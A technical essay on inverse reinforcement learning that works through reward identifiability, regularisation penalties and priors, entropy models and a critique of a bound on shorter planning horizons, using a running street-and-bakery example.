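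Now the person starts once from the market. The bookshop is one step away, but they walk through the underpass and reach the restaurant in three steps. Avoiding the underpass would have taken five steps and made the walk worth 5.90. The route they took is worth 7.29 plus 0.9 times the underpass reward, so that reward can't be lower than about −1.5. If the underpass reward is zero, the bookshop reward is at most 8.1, because the person passed up 0.9 times that reward for a walk worth 7.29. This walk shows that the bookshop is worth no more than dinner, even with the most pleasant underpass that the earlier walks allow.

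Repeated demonstrations are more useful when people make mistakes. If the person walks from home to dinner ten times without exception, it is less likely that the bookshop is nearly as attractive. But the person chooses among the same options from the same place each time and still has little reason to visit the underpass, so its reward remains very uncertain.

### Other environments and other discount factors

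Observing people in different situations can also remove most of the ambiguity that shaping causes. Suppose the learner knows the complete policies of two people who share a reward function but live in different environments or have different, known discount factors. Cao and colleagues prove that these policies determine the reward up to an added constant, as long as the two situations differ enough. Each policy gives an expression for the reward that contains its own unknown function V, and the two expressions must be equal for every state and action. With 100 states and four actions, this gives 400 equations for 200 unknowns, since each V has one value per state.

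The street shows how this works with discount factors. Suppose two people both value dinner at 10 and the pastry at 3, and both are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. The patient one, with γ = 0.9, walks on 98.6% of the time, so

0.729 × dinner − pastry = 4.29

The true values satisfy this equation, but so do a dinner worth 5.9 and a worthless pastry. The impatient one, with γ = 0.5, buys the pastry 85% of the time, so

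0.125 × dinner − pastry = −1.75

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.604 × dinner = 6.04, so dinner is worth 10 and the pastry 3. No constant is left over because the learner sets the value of the rest of the street to zero.

If the second person had γ = 0.85, the subtraction would leave only 0.115 × dinner. An error of 0.1 in the measured difference would then move the estimate for dinner by 0.87, compared with 0.17 before. Cao and colleagues warn that this kind of sensitivity matters in practice, because the learner must always estimate policies from limited data. The method also assumes that the learner knows both discount factors and that the two people want exactly the same things.

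Cao and colleagues' condition makes it hard to judge whether two situations differ enough. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with an equivalent test on the rank of a matrix, which a computer can check directly. When the two situations share an environment and differ only in discount factor, the test requires the available actions to differ enough in where they lead. Restricting the reward to a few known features makes it easier to identify.

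Rolland and colleagues find that if part of the state changes regardless of what anyone does, as the weather does, behaviour can't identify the reward even up to a constant, no matter how many people are observed. For example, someone may love sunny days, but nothing they do can make a day sunny, so the preference never affects their choices. The learner may still be able to plan well in a new environment, and the researchers give a condition under which any reward that fits two people's behaviour leads to an optimal policy in a third environment.

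A deadline can provide variety within a single environment. With one step left, a person's choice depends only on the immediate reward and on where they finish, but with ten steps left it also depends on what they can reach later. Cao and colleagues prove that a learner can use these changes to identify a reward that stays the same over time, again up to a constant, if the learner knows the value of each final state. The person must also be able to reach every state by a common time, and the possible routes must be varied enough.

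These identification results assume complete knowledge of the policies. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) provides a method for finite sets of demonstrations from several environments. The method searches for a single reward that minimizes the experts' combined shortfall from optimal performance, and the paper bounds the number of demonstrations needed.

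### Choosing where to watch

When demonstrations are expensive but environments are easy to change, the learner can choose the environment for the next demonstration. For example, a robotics lab can change an object's weight more easily than it can pay for another hour of a skilled operator's time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for this. The algorithm first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn, until its estimate of the reward is reliable enough to guide the choice. After that, it always picks the environment that would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

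Villin and colleagues judge the learned reward by how much a policy trained on it loses under the true reward, in the environment where that loss is largest. They prove that, after an initial phase, this loss falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on how many environments are available. For an environment outside the available set, the bound has an extra term for the parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal, and more demonstrations do not reduce that term.

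Tests of the method used simulated experts in sets of 100 random mazes. A version that skipped the initial phase needed 20 demonstrations to perform as well as cycling through the mazes did with 100. The version with the guarantee took about 60 demonstrations to catch up with it. The algorithm often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. The expert then moved at random, which showed that no square within reach was better than another.

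Another experiment gave each method 100 demonstrations from a varied set of ten environments and then tested it in 1,000 new ones. The worst-case loss was 0.126 when the learner chose the environments without an initial phase and 0.196 when it cycled through them. With a single environment, the loss was 0.244 for IRL and 0.200 for behaviour cloning, so the copied policy transferred better than the learned reward. Learned rewards carried over to new situations better than copied behaviour, as the usual argument for IRL holds, only when the demonstrations came from several environments.

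### When nobody demonstrates perfectly

Real demonstrators make mistakes, and different people make different ones. If one demonstrator is optimal, adding imperfect ones can narrow the feasible set of reward functions further, but it also makes the set harder to estimate from samples, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024).

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives the learner an upper limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible performance. The learner keeps only the rewards under which everyone stays within their limit. Suppose someone at the market had walked the long way round to the restaurant. A learner that assumed the person chose perfectly would conclude that the underpass is unpleasant, with a reward of −1.5 or lower. If the learner allowed for a shortfall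 of 1.5, a neutral underpass would remain possible, because the detour would then fall short of the best route by only 1.39.

Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that it definitely shrinks if

ε′ < α / |Z|

where ε′ is the new person's permitted shortfall, α is the share of their discounted time spent on state-action pairs that nobody had demonstrated before, and |Z| is the number of pairs already covered. With 50 pairs covered and 20% of the time spent elsewhere, ε′ must be below 0.004, on a scale where the rewards of all pairs add up to 1. Someone who only repeats what others have done has α = 0 and can never meet this condition. Repetition could still narrow the set in some cases, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

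With enough coverage, the remaining rewards can come close to those that make the best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. Kim and colleagues also construct examples in which maximum-entropy and ranking-based methods keep a fixed error while their own bound becomes arbitrarily small. But their guarantees require that the limits not be set too low, because a limit that is too low can exclude the true reward. A constant reward is never excluded, since every policy is optimal under it, so the learner needs another criterion for choosing among the remaining rewards.

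## Penalties, priors and restricted reward classes

Many rewards fit the same behaviour, so most methods add a term to the objective that favours simple rewards. The definition of "simple" is an assumption about the person, though papers rarely present it as one.

### The L1 penalty

Ng and Russell's linear program subtracts an L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. The penalty grows by the same λ for each unit of reward, so a state's reward stays at exactly zero unless its first unit improves the fit by more than λ. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, rewrite the program for modern software and justify the penalty by a belief that rewards should be as sparse as possible. For a person, this means caring about a few situations and being indifferent to all the others. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points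 out that one of Ng and Russell's reward functions gave a reward in only one state, so the assumption was true by construction in that case.

Zhu and colleagues prove that when the penalty strength λ is above a critical value, λmax, the best reward is zero everywhere. They suggest setting λ just below λmax to find the simplest reward that still explains some of the behavior. In the example of the street with the bakery, λmax is 1, and just below it the reward explains the walk only by a dislike of pastries.

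Zhu and colleagues also let a designer require that rewards are never negative, if there is reason to believe this. On the street, this constraint lowers λmax to 0.729, and the program then attributes the same walk to a reward for dinner alone. The behaviour is identical in both cases, so the constraint determines whether the program infers that the person loves dinner or hates pastries. The cap on rewards is also arbitrary, since Zhu and colleagues let users choose any positive number. The cap sets the scale of the learned rewards, so a reward of 100 doesn't show that the person cares a great deal.

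Zhu and colleagues tested the program on a 16-by-16 grid, giving it the optimal action in every square. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 means proportional and a random reward would score about 0. The best action under the recovered reward matched the true best action in 94% of squares. That is a good result, but a complete policy is far from sparse feedback.

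The program also works poorly for people who pursue several goals in turn. Someone who walks north for one errand and south for the next may take different actions in the same square. Zhu and colleagues warn that the program is then likely to return a reward of zero everywhere. They suggest splitting the record where the goal changes and inferring a separate reward for each part.

### A value that matters one evening in fifty

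A penalty on the reward is equivalent to a prior belief about it. Taking logarithms of Bayes' rule gives

log P(R | choices) = log P(choices | R) + log P(R) + constant

so the most probable reward maximises the fit to the choices plus the logarithm of the prior. An L1 penalty corresponds to a prior proportional to exp(−λ|reward|), which has a sharp peak at zero. A penalty on the squared reward corresponds to a bell curve centred on zero. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that most earlier IRL algorithms fit this scheme. Choi and Kim (2015), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to model how far the demonstrators fall short of optimal behaviour.

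Suppose a musician plays on the person's only route to dinner on one evening in fifty. Stopping to listen is worth 2 more to the person than walking on, so at β = 1 they stop 88% of the time. On the other 49 evenings, they behave the same whatever they think of music. The learner knows everything else and estimates the value w of stopping by maximising

log-probability of the choices − 2 × |w|

At w = 0, the model predicts that the person stops half the time. After n encounters and k stops, the slope of the log-probability at that point is k − n/2. The estimate stays at zero unless this slope is above 2 or below −2. After about 200 evenings, the person has stopped in all four encounters, which gives a slope of exactly 2, so the estimate is still zero. A fifth stop raises it to 0.41.

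| Encounters (approximate evenings) | Stops | Estimate without a penalty | With the L1 penalty | With a bell-shaped prior, standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | any value fits | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (200) | 4 | grows without limit | 0 | 1.04 |
| 10 (500) | 9 | 2.20 | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| 20 (1,000) | 18 | 2.20 | 1.39 | 1.54 |
| 100 (5,000) | 88 | 1.99 | 1.82 | 1.83 |

If the person stopped at exactly their long-run rate, the L1 estimate would first rise above zero at the sixth encounter and reach 1.5 at about the thirty-second, after roughly 1,600 evenings. With the bell-shaped prior, the estimate also starts at zero, but the prior's pull is weak there, so the first stop moves the estimate to 0.40.

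This recovery depends on the learner adding up the log-probabilities of all its observations, which lets the evidence eventually outweigh a fixed penalty. If it maximises the average log-probability per observation instead, and records one decision each evening, the musician contributes only a fiftieth of that average. The learned value is then nonzero only if the penalty strength is below 0.02 × 0.38, or about 0.0076. At a strength of 0.01, it would still be zero after a million evenings.

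Ng and Russell's basic program avoids this problem because it counts each state once, however rarely anyone visits it. Rarely visited states become a problem when the learner has to estimate the policy from recorded visits.

### Entropy and temperature

Entropy regularisation changes the assumed behaviour of the person. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the person maximises

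expected sum over time steps t of γᵗ × (reward + τ × entropy of the person's choice)

The entropy is larger when the person spreads their choices more evenly over the available actions. The temperature τ sets how much weight the person gives to this entropy, and as τ approaches zero, the person becomes an ordinary optimal planner. At any positive temperature, the best policy is the softmax rule of maximum causal entropy IRL, with the values divided by τ.

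Regularising the policy gives each reward exactly one optimal policy. Under a constant reward, that policy chooses every action equally often, so a demonstrator who prefers one action to another rules out a constant reward. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives this as the reason to regularise, and develops methods that work with regularisers other than the usual Shannon entropy.

The temperature τ also sets the scale of the inferred reward. Stopping for the musician 88% of the time implies a value of 2τ, and stopping 73% of the time implies a value of τ. If the learner assigns two people with these rates the same temperature, it infers that the first likes the music twice as much. But if the second person is twice as erratic, both like the music equally. The standard model also uses one temperature for all situations, so it infers a strong desire from a fixed habit.

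Entropy still leaves the ambiguity that comes from shaping, so Belomestny and colleagues add a second criterion. Among all the compatible rewards, they choose the one with the smallest mean square, weighting each state and action by how often the person is in that state and takes that action. This least-squares reward is unique, and they call it canonical, meaning that it is a standard representative of all the compatible rewards.

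The least-squares criterion can assign a negative reward to something a person enjoys. Suppose a person chooses every day between coffee, worth 3 to them, and tea, worth 1, at τ = 1. They choose coffee 88% of the time. Shaping can only shift both rewards by the same amount here, and the least-squares shift makes their frequency-weighted average zero. Coffee gets a reward of 0.24 and tea gets −1.76. The difference of 2 is correct, so a learner can still use these rewards to predict choices between coffee and tea. But if the coffee runs out and an assistant can choose between serving tea and serving nothing, it will serve nothing because tea's reward is negative, although the person would have enjoyed the tea.

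The same thing happens in larger problems. When the process never ends, adding a constant to the reward at every step is a form of shaping. The least-squares reward therefore always averages zero over the person's own behaviour, so it can't show whether their situation is good or bad for them overall.

Belomestny and colleagues' algorithm first fits a policy to the demonstrations by penalised maximum likelihood, which is behaviour cloning, and then computes the reward from that policy. If a model with a limited number of parameters can represent the person's policy, the squared error falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of observed steps. If the learner assumes only that the action values vary smoothly with the state, the error falls roughly as

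N^(−2s/(2s + d))

where s measures the smoothness and d is the number of dimensions of the state. With s = 2 and four dimensions, reducing the squared error tenfold takes about 100 times as much data. With twelve dimensions, it takes about 10,000 times as much. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent for a closely related problem, in which the shaping is fixed in advance, so a cleverer estimator is unlikely to help much.

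These results measure error as distance from the canonical reward, not from the person's true reward, so more data would bring the coffee drinker's learned rewards closer to 0.24 and −1.76. The analysis also assumes that the learner knows γ and τ, and it weights the error in each state by how often the person visits that state. An error of 2 in a state where the person spends 1% of their time adds only 0.04 to the squared error, so a learner can satisfy the bound while missing a rare but important value.

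### Rewards built from a few features

Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of known features, as Abbeel and Ng do, can let the learner infer the musician's value before the first encounter. If one feature is live music, and the person regularly passes a café with a band, their choices there determine the weight on music everywhere. This assumes that music is worth the same in a café and on the street, and that its value adds to the values of the other features.

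Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features lets a learner infer more from a few demonstrations. In a doctoral thesis on learning from a limited number of demonstrations, Vroman found that maximum-likelihood estimation identified linear rewards quickly from optimal or near-optimal behaviour. Vroman then extended the method to more general functions of the features, which relaxes the linearity assumption, though the learner still needs the right features.

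If the list of features leaves out music, the musician's estimated value is zero at every sample size. The learner has to attribute the stops to a listed feature, such as resting, or to noise. It therefore never discovers the person's taste for music, whereas an L1 penalty on the total log-probability only delays that discovery by a few hundred evenings.

Belomestny and colleagues describe a partial check on whether the list of features is complete. The learner finds the reward closest to a weighted sum of the features, out of all those compatible with the behaviour. The remaining distance measures how much of that reward the features do not capture, so a large distance suggests that some features are missing. But this distance also weights states by how often the person visits them, so the check is weakest for rare situations.

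### Learning the prior from other people

A learner can also take its prior from other people or other tasks. According to Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, the standard methods infer a separate reward for each person by default, which wastes data. The earlier work they list on experts with different reward functions includes Gleave and Habryka (2018) and Yu and colleagues (2019). Yu and colleagues used deep generative models to capture the structure that those reward functions share. Babes and colleagues (2011) had earlier grouped demonstrations by task and learned one reward per group. Yao and colleagues pool rewards fully, assuming that everyone has the same reward function and differs only in discount factor.

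Suppose the learner has watched many of the neighbours, and their values for the musician average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. For a new resident, it uses a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation as its prior. For most residents, this works well from the first evening and far better than a prior centred on zero.

If the new resident instead dislikes the music, with a value of −1, and stops only 27% of the time, the learner's estimate takes about 26 encounters, or 1,300 evenings, to fall below zero. If the neighbours' standard deviation had been 1 instead of 0.5, it would take about seven encounters. A pooled prior assumes that the new person is typical of the group, so it misjudges people with unusual values. Priors drawn from a group of very similar people are especially risky, because they make the learner too confident about everyone else.

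### Choosing which error to risk

Nothing can be inferred about unseen states without assumptions like these. In the first row of the table, with no encounters and no penalty, every value for the music fits equally well, so a planner has no basis for choosing one. Setting the value to zero is also an assumption, because the planner then acts as if the person were indifferent to music. Since some assumption is necessary, it is useful to compare them by how much damage each does when it is wrong.

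A mistaken estimate does less harm if later evidence can correct it. If an assistant overestimates how much a person values a musician's playing, the person hears the musician too often and can show by walking on that they don't care for the music. If the assistant estimates the value at zero, it may choose a route that avoids the musician, and without further encounters the estimate stays at zero. This is a reason to prefer priors wide enough for a few observations to shift over missing features and penalties on averages, whose effects further observation may never correct.

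A learner can also keep the whole posterior distribution. After the person has stopped in all four encounters with the musician, zero is still the most probable value under the prior that corresponds to the L1 penalty. But the posterior mean is 0.72, and the probability that the person likes the music at least a little is 85%. Suppose the musician is playing tonight, and a new shortcut would save the person a walk worth 0.5 but miss the music. An assistant that plans with the most probable value takes the shortcut, while one that plans with the mean keeps to the usual route. Ramachandran and Amir proved that planning with the mean minimises expected loss.

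A cautious assistant could choose either route here. The middle 90% of the posterior runs from about −0.26 to 2.17. An assistant that judges each route by its value at the bottom of that range takes the shortcut, because the shortcut's 0.5 is more than the usual route's −0.26. An assistant that limits its regret, meaning how much better the other route might have been, keeps to the usual route, because the shortcut could turn out to be worse by 1.67 and the usual route by only 0.76. Assuming the worst about uncertain things can therefore deprive a person of something they probably value. Limiting regret seems the better rule when the uncertain thing is already part of someone's life.

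The assistant could also ask the person. After the four encounters, knowing the true value before choosing a route would be worth about 0.19 on average, so asking is worthwhile if the inconvenience to the person is smaller than that. Before any encounters, knowing the value would be worth 0.20 under the bell-shaped prior but only 0.09 under the L1 prior, which puts most of its probability near zero. A prior that is too narrow therefore also makes the assistant less likely to ask about things it has never seen the person choose.

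## Why a shorter planning horizon can reduce overfitting

Penalties and priors constrain the inferred reward directly. A learner can also try to reduce overfitting by using a shorter planning horizon while it infers the reward. The idea comes from ordinary planning, where the planner knows the reward but has to learn from data how the world works.

### Planning with an inaccurate map

Suppose a planner knows that dinner is worth 10 and the pastry 3, and that the true discount factor is 0.9. The restaurant opens one evening in four, but the planner has checked only once and found it open, so it believes that the restaurant always opens. Planning with γ = 0.9, it values the walk at 7.29 and sets off, although the walk is worth only 1.82. Planning with γ = 0.5, it values the walk at 1.25 and buys the pastry, which is the better choice. With the shorter horizon, the planner ignores a distant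 reward for which it has poor evidence. However, a planner with this horizon would also ignore a restaurant that opens nine evenings in ten, where the walk is worth 6.56.

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studied this trade-off. The planner estimates the transition function from samples and plans on that estimate with a discount factor γ that it chooses. It then acts in the real environment, where its performance is measured with the true discount factor γ0. The planning loss is the largest gap in any state between the planner's performance and that of the best possible policy.

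In simulations on 1,000 random environments with γ0 = 0.99, a higher γ steadily improved the planner's results on its own estimated model. In the real environment, results improved up to an intermediate γ and then got worse. The best γ rose as the planner collected more samples. Models that are too flexible for their training data show the same pattern of improvement and decline in other areas of machine learning.

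Jiang and colleagues explain this by counting the policies that could be optimal for a fixed reward function if the transition function could be anything. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters, so only one policy can be optimal, provided that no state has a tie for the best immediate reward. At a γ close enough to 1, at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies can be optimal, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 policies.

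They also prove that raising γ never removes a policy from the class. Suppose a policy is optimal at γ = 0.5 in some world. In a slower version of that world, each action has an 89% chance of leaving the agent where it is and otherwise works as before. Every policy's value at γ = 0.9 in the slower world is five times its value at γ = 0.5 in the original, so the policies rank in the same order. The same policy is therefore optimal at γ = 0.9 for some transition function.

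A larger policy class gives a planner more policies that might fit the errors in its model. The resulting bound on the planning loss has two terms. The first measures the loss from discounting too heavily, and it shrinks to zero as γ approaches γ0. The second measures the effect of the inaccurate model, and it grows with γ and shrinks with more samples. The bound is lowest at an intermediate γ that rises with the amount of data.

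This count depends on holding the reward fixed. Jiang and colleagues warn that if the reward could vary along with the transitions, every policy could be optimal at every γ. Their second analysis uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random noise, and lets the planner estimate the reward. But that planner observes noisy samples of the reward, whereas an IRL learner sees only behaviour. They also show by simulation, but do not prove, that this complexity grows with γ.

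### Other explanations for the same effect

A shorter horizon can also help when the errors come from approximating the value function. In *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, Petrik and Scherrer (2008) trained a program to play Tetris, where a cleared line counts the same whenever it comes, so the natural discount factor γ is 1. The program cleared about 4,000 lines per game when trained with γ = 1, and a little over 20,000 when trained with a γ between 0.84 and 0.88.

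Petrik and Scherrer show that the standard error bounds, which fall as γ falls, are too loose to explain the improvement. At γ = 0.999, a bound can overstate the true error by a factor of up to 1,000. They suggest that the improvement comes from the timing of rewards. A Tetris player clears a line about every 2.5 moves on average, while approximation errors enter at every move, so heavier discounting removes more error than reward.

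Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, found an exact link with the penalties used elsewhere in machine learning. They studied temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of a state by repeatedly comparing it with the observed reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Replacing γ0 with a lower γ gives the same estimates as keeping γ0, multiplying the rewards by γ0/γ, reducing the learning rate to match, and adding the penalty

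(γ0 − γ)/(2γ) × V(state)²

With γ0 = 0.99, lowering γ to 0.9 is equivalent to a penalty strength of 0.05, and lowering it to 0.5 is equivalent to 0.49.

The penalty applies each time a state appears in the data, so it has little effect on rarely visited states and none on unvisited ones. In tests on small grids, Amit and colleagues found that a lower γ helped most when there was little data and it was spread evenly over the states. An ordinary penalty on squared parameters worked about as well there. A small set of demonstrations seldom covers the states evenly, and the learner's main difficulty is with the states that the demonstrations miss.

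If the planner's model is accurate, there is nothing to overfit, so a shorter horizon can only save computation or lose value. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identify properties of the reward and transitions that limit this loss.

### Extending the argument to inferred rewards

Xu and colleagues extend the argument to IRL. Their learner is given the states, actions and transitions, but not the person's reward R0 or discount factor γ0. It receives N state-action pairs, drawn independently and evenly across the states, from a person who always takes the single best action. It infers a reward and uses it to plan with an effective discount factor γ̂ no higher than γ0. They again measure the loss using R0 and γ0, in the state where it is largest.

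The method extends the feasible reward set of Metelli and colleagues by letting the discount factor vary. Each discount factor γ̂ has its own set of feasible rewards, so the learner searches over pairs of a reward and a discount factor.

Xu and colleagues next adapt Metelli and colleagues' bound, which relates errors in the reward to errors in the estimated policy. Because the transitions are known, they keep only the ζ part of the bound, where ζ(s, a) is how much worse an untaken action is than the person's own choice. To estimate the policy, the learner fills in the person's most frequent action in each state it has observed and leaves the other states blank. The ζ part applies only where this estimate includes an action that the person does not take.

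To limit this error, they use McDiarmid's inequality, a result about quantities computed from many independent samples. If changing any one sample can change the quantity only slightly, the quantity is unlikely to stray far from its average. With probability at least 1 − δ, they conclude,

reward error ≤ Rmax/(1−γ̂) × √(log(|S||Π|/δ) / (2N))

where Rmax is the largest possible reward and |Π| is the number of policies that can be optimal at γ̂. The reward may be any function that has a single best immediate action in each state. They argue that |Π| is 1 at γ̂ = 0, never falls as γ̂ rises, and can reach at least |S| × (|A|−1)^(|S|−1) as γ̂ approaches 1.

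An error in the reward can recur at every step, so over the horizon it can build up to 1/(1−γ̂) times its size. It can also count twice, because the learner may overrate its own policy while underrating the person's. Adding the cost of discounting too heavily gives the final theorem, which Xu and colleagues state, with a slightly different constant in the logarithm, as

loss ≤ 2Rmax/(1−γ̂)² × √(log(|S||Π|/(2δ)) / (2N)) + Rmax × (γ0−γ̂)/((1−γ0)(1−γ̂))

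The first term rises with γ̂ and the second falls. Jiang and colleagues proved the same bound, apart from minor constants, for known rewards.

### How much the bound guarantees

The bound is easier to read with x = 1/(1−γ̂) and x0 = 1/(1−γ0), which are the two horizons in steps. It becomes

loss ≤ Rmax × [(x0 − x) + c × x²], where c = √(2 log(|S||Π|/(2δ)) / N)

This simplification and the numbers below are not from the paper. Each extra step of horizon reduces the first part by 1 and increases the second. If c is the same at every horizon, the bound is smallest at x = 1/(2c), where it equals x0 − 1/(4c).

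In a world with 100 states, four actions, γ0 = 0.99, N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, c is about 0.155 if |Π| is set to 100 × 3⁹⁹, the paper's figure for γ̂ near 1. The bound is then lowest at x = 3.2, or γ̂ = 0.69, where it is about 98 Rmax. This is only slightly below 100 Rmax, which no policy's loss can exceed at this γ0 because discounted rewards between 0 and Rmax cannot add up to more than that.

| Observations N | γ̂ with the lowest bound | Bound, in units of Rmax |
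|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 99.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 98.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.90 | 94.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.97 | 83.9 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.99 | 49.0 |

With 10,000 observations, the learner sees each state about 100 times. This person always takes the same action in a given state, so one observation per state would be enough to copy them perfectly. Yet the theorem still allows almost the largest possible loss.

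The bound is uninformative whenever a shortened horizon minimises it. Its lowest value is x0 − x/2, where x is the horizon that minimises it. If x is shorter than x0, this value is more than half of x0, so the bound allows a loss of more than half the maximum. In this example, a shortened horizon minimises the bound until there are about 9.6 million observations. Below about 960 observations, where feedback is actually sparse, the bound is lowest at γ̂ = 0, which means not planning ahead at all, but in Xu and colleagues' own experiments the best γ̂ was high when data were scarcest.

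At best, the theorem indicates the direction of the effect. It may not support even that, because its proof has gaps in how it counts policies, which discount factor it uses, and what its error term measures.

### Does a shorter horizon allow fewer policies?

At γ̂ = 0, each allowed reward has a single optimal policy, because it has a single best immediate action in each state. But different rewards can have different best actions, and the class Π includes the optimal policies of all of them, so |Π| can be greater than 1. The appendix's argument that |Π| = 1 covers only a single reward.

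For any policy, a reward of 1 for the action it prescribes in each state and 0 for every other action satisfies Xu and colleagues' condition. Following the policy then earns the maximum reward at every step, so the policy is optimal at every discount factor. All 4¹⁰⁰ policies in the example are therefore in the class at both γ̂ = 0 and γ̂ = 0.99, which is the problem Jiang and colleagues had warned about.

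The count of 1 would be right if the best immediate action in each state had to be the same for all allowed rewards. Xu and colleagues' construction for γ̂ near 1 holds these actions fixed, so this may be what they intended. With this restriction, the class would be larger at γ̂ = 0.5 than at γ̂ = 0 but would not grow further.

Their own argument shows why. To prove that a policy optimal at γ remains available at γ′, they subtract the same amount from the reward of every action in a state:

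new R(s, a) = R(s, a) − (1 − γ/γ′) × V(s)

where V is the optimal value under the old reward and γ. All values are then multiplied by γ/γ′, the ranking of policies stays the same, and so does the best immediate action in each state. They use this to go from a lower discount factor to a higher one. It works equally well in the other direction, as long as both are above zero.

In the street example with γ = 0.9, the positions from the bakery to the restaurant have values of 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10. Moving to γ′ = 0.5 means adding 0.8 times these values to the rewards. The pastry is then worth 8.83, the three steps earn 5.83, 6.48 and 7.20, and dinner earns 18. A person with γ′ = 0.5 values the walk at 13.12 and passes the bakery, because the added reward along the way makes up for their impatience.

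Limiting the size of rewards does not prevent this, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the best policies unchanged. Letting the reward depend only on the state, as in Ng and Russell's linear program, does not help either. For any function V, the reward R(s) = V(s) − γ̂ × (the largest expected V of the next state over all actions) has V as its optimal value function. The available policies are therefore those that always choose an action with the highest expected V of the next state, for some choice of V, and this set of policies does not depend on γ̂.

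So the horizon does not control the complexity of the policy class unless something else restricts the rewards. The bound still has a minimum at an intermediate γ̂, because the trade-off comes from the factor 1/(1−γ̂)². The size of the class only shifts the minimum. In the example, it lies at 0.66 if |Π| is 4¹⁰⁰ at every γ̂, and at 0.93 if |Π| is 1 at every γ̂.

### Which discount factor belongs in the reward error

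One of the two factors of 1/(1−γ̂) is correct and comes from adding up reward errors over the learner's horizon. The other comes from the bound on ζ. For the true reward, ζ depends on the person's discount factor, γ0, so its bound is Rmax/(1−γ0). Xu and colleagues give this bound when they state the result, but they use Rmax/(1−γ̂) when they apply McDiarmid's inequality. In the example, the first bound is 100 Rmax and the second, at γ̂ = 0.69, is 3.2 Rmax.

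With the larger limit, the bound becomes

loss ≤ Rmax × [(x0 − x) + c × x0 × x]

For constant c, this expression is linear in x, so its minimum is at one end of the range. The best choice is γ̂ = 0 if c × x0 is above 1 and γ̂ = γ0 if it is below 1. In the example, the best choice switches at about 2.4 million observations. An intermediate γ̂ could be best only if |Π| grew with γ̂, but |Π| doesn't grow except for the jump at zero.

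The result linking reward error to policy error has a related problem. Its proof finds a suitable reward at γ̂ by inverting a matrix with one row per state-action pair but only one column per state, and this matrix has no ordinary inverse when there is more than one action. The result holds when γ̂ equals γ0, because the proof then doesn't need the inverse, but it can fail for a shorter horizon.

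A planning horizon that is too short causes an error that no number of demonstrations removes. Suppose the learner knows the person's whole policy on the street, so the policy error is zero. With a pastry worth 3, a dinner worth 10 and γ̂ = 0.5, the best plan is to buy the pastry. The true reward therefore does not explain why the person walks on to dinner, and the estimated set excludes it. The closest reward that does explain the walk lowers the pastry by about 0.61 and raises dinner and each of the three steps by the same amount.

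### An error term that is always zero

In the theorem, the person always takes the same action in a given state. The learner's estimate includes that action for each observed state and no action for the others. Because the estimate never includes an action the person does not take, the error term is zero for every possible sample. Xu and colleagues calculate that the term is zero on average and interpret this as a lack of systematic bias. They then bound the term's deviation from that average, although the deviation is always zero.

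The limit is true, but it does not measure overfitting, because overfitting affects the states that the learner has not seen. In those states, the estimate does not rule out any action. If the learner uses the person's discount factor, the estimated set contains the true reward whether the learner has one observation or ten thousand, so the distance from the true reward to the nearest candidate is zero in both cases. But the set also contains many wrong rewards, and the learner has to pick one reward from it.

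Xu and colleagues acknowledge part of this in their appendix, where they note that most algorithms select a single reward by some criterion, and that this reward's error may differ from the distance between the two feasible sets. For maximum-entropy IRL, they rely on experiments to show that their conclusions still apply.

The appendix and the main text also differ on the effect of more data. The bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N in the main text but grows in proportion to √N in the appendix. The appendix version follows from the stated assumptions, because one sample can fill in a whole state, and this effect does not shrink as N grows. The appendix's explanation is that larger errors become less likely with more data, but the calculation has already fixed the probability at δ, so the bound does get looser. Both bounds hold because the error term is zero, but neither supports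 a claim that the learned reward improves at a rate of 1/√N.

### When a shorter horizon does restrict the learner

The step from a reward error to a loss is correct and does not depend on any of this. If the inferred reward lies between 0 and Rmax and differs from the true one by at most a share e of Rmax, then for any γ̂ up to γ0

loss ≤ Rmax × [(x0 − x) + 2e × x]

If the reward error e is the same at every horizon, the person's own horizon gives the lowest bound whenever e is below one half. A shorter horizon then improves the bound only if it makes the inferred reward accurate enough. With γ0 = 0.99, the bound is 200e at the person's horizon and at least 90 at γ̂ = 0.9. The shorter horizon can therefore give a lower bound only if the reward inferred at 0.99 is wrong by more than 45% of Rmax in some state. A shorter horizon can also make the inferred reward less accurate, as it did for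 the learner that needed a dinner worth more than 24 to explain the walk.

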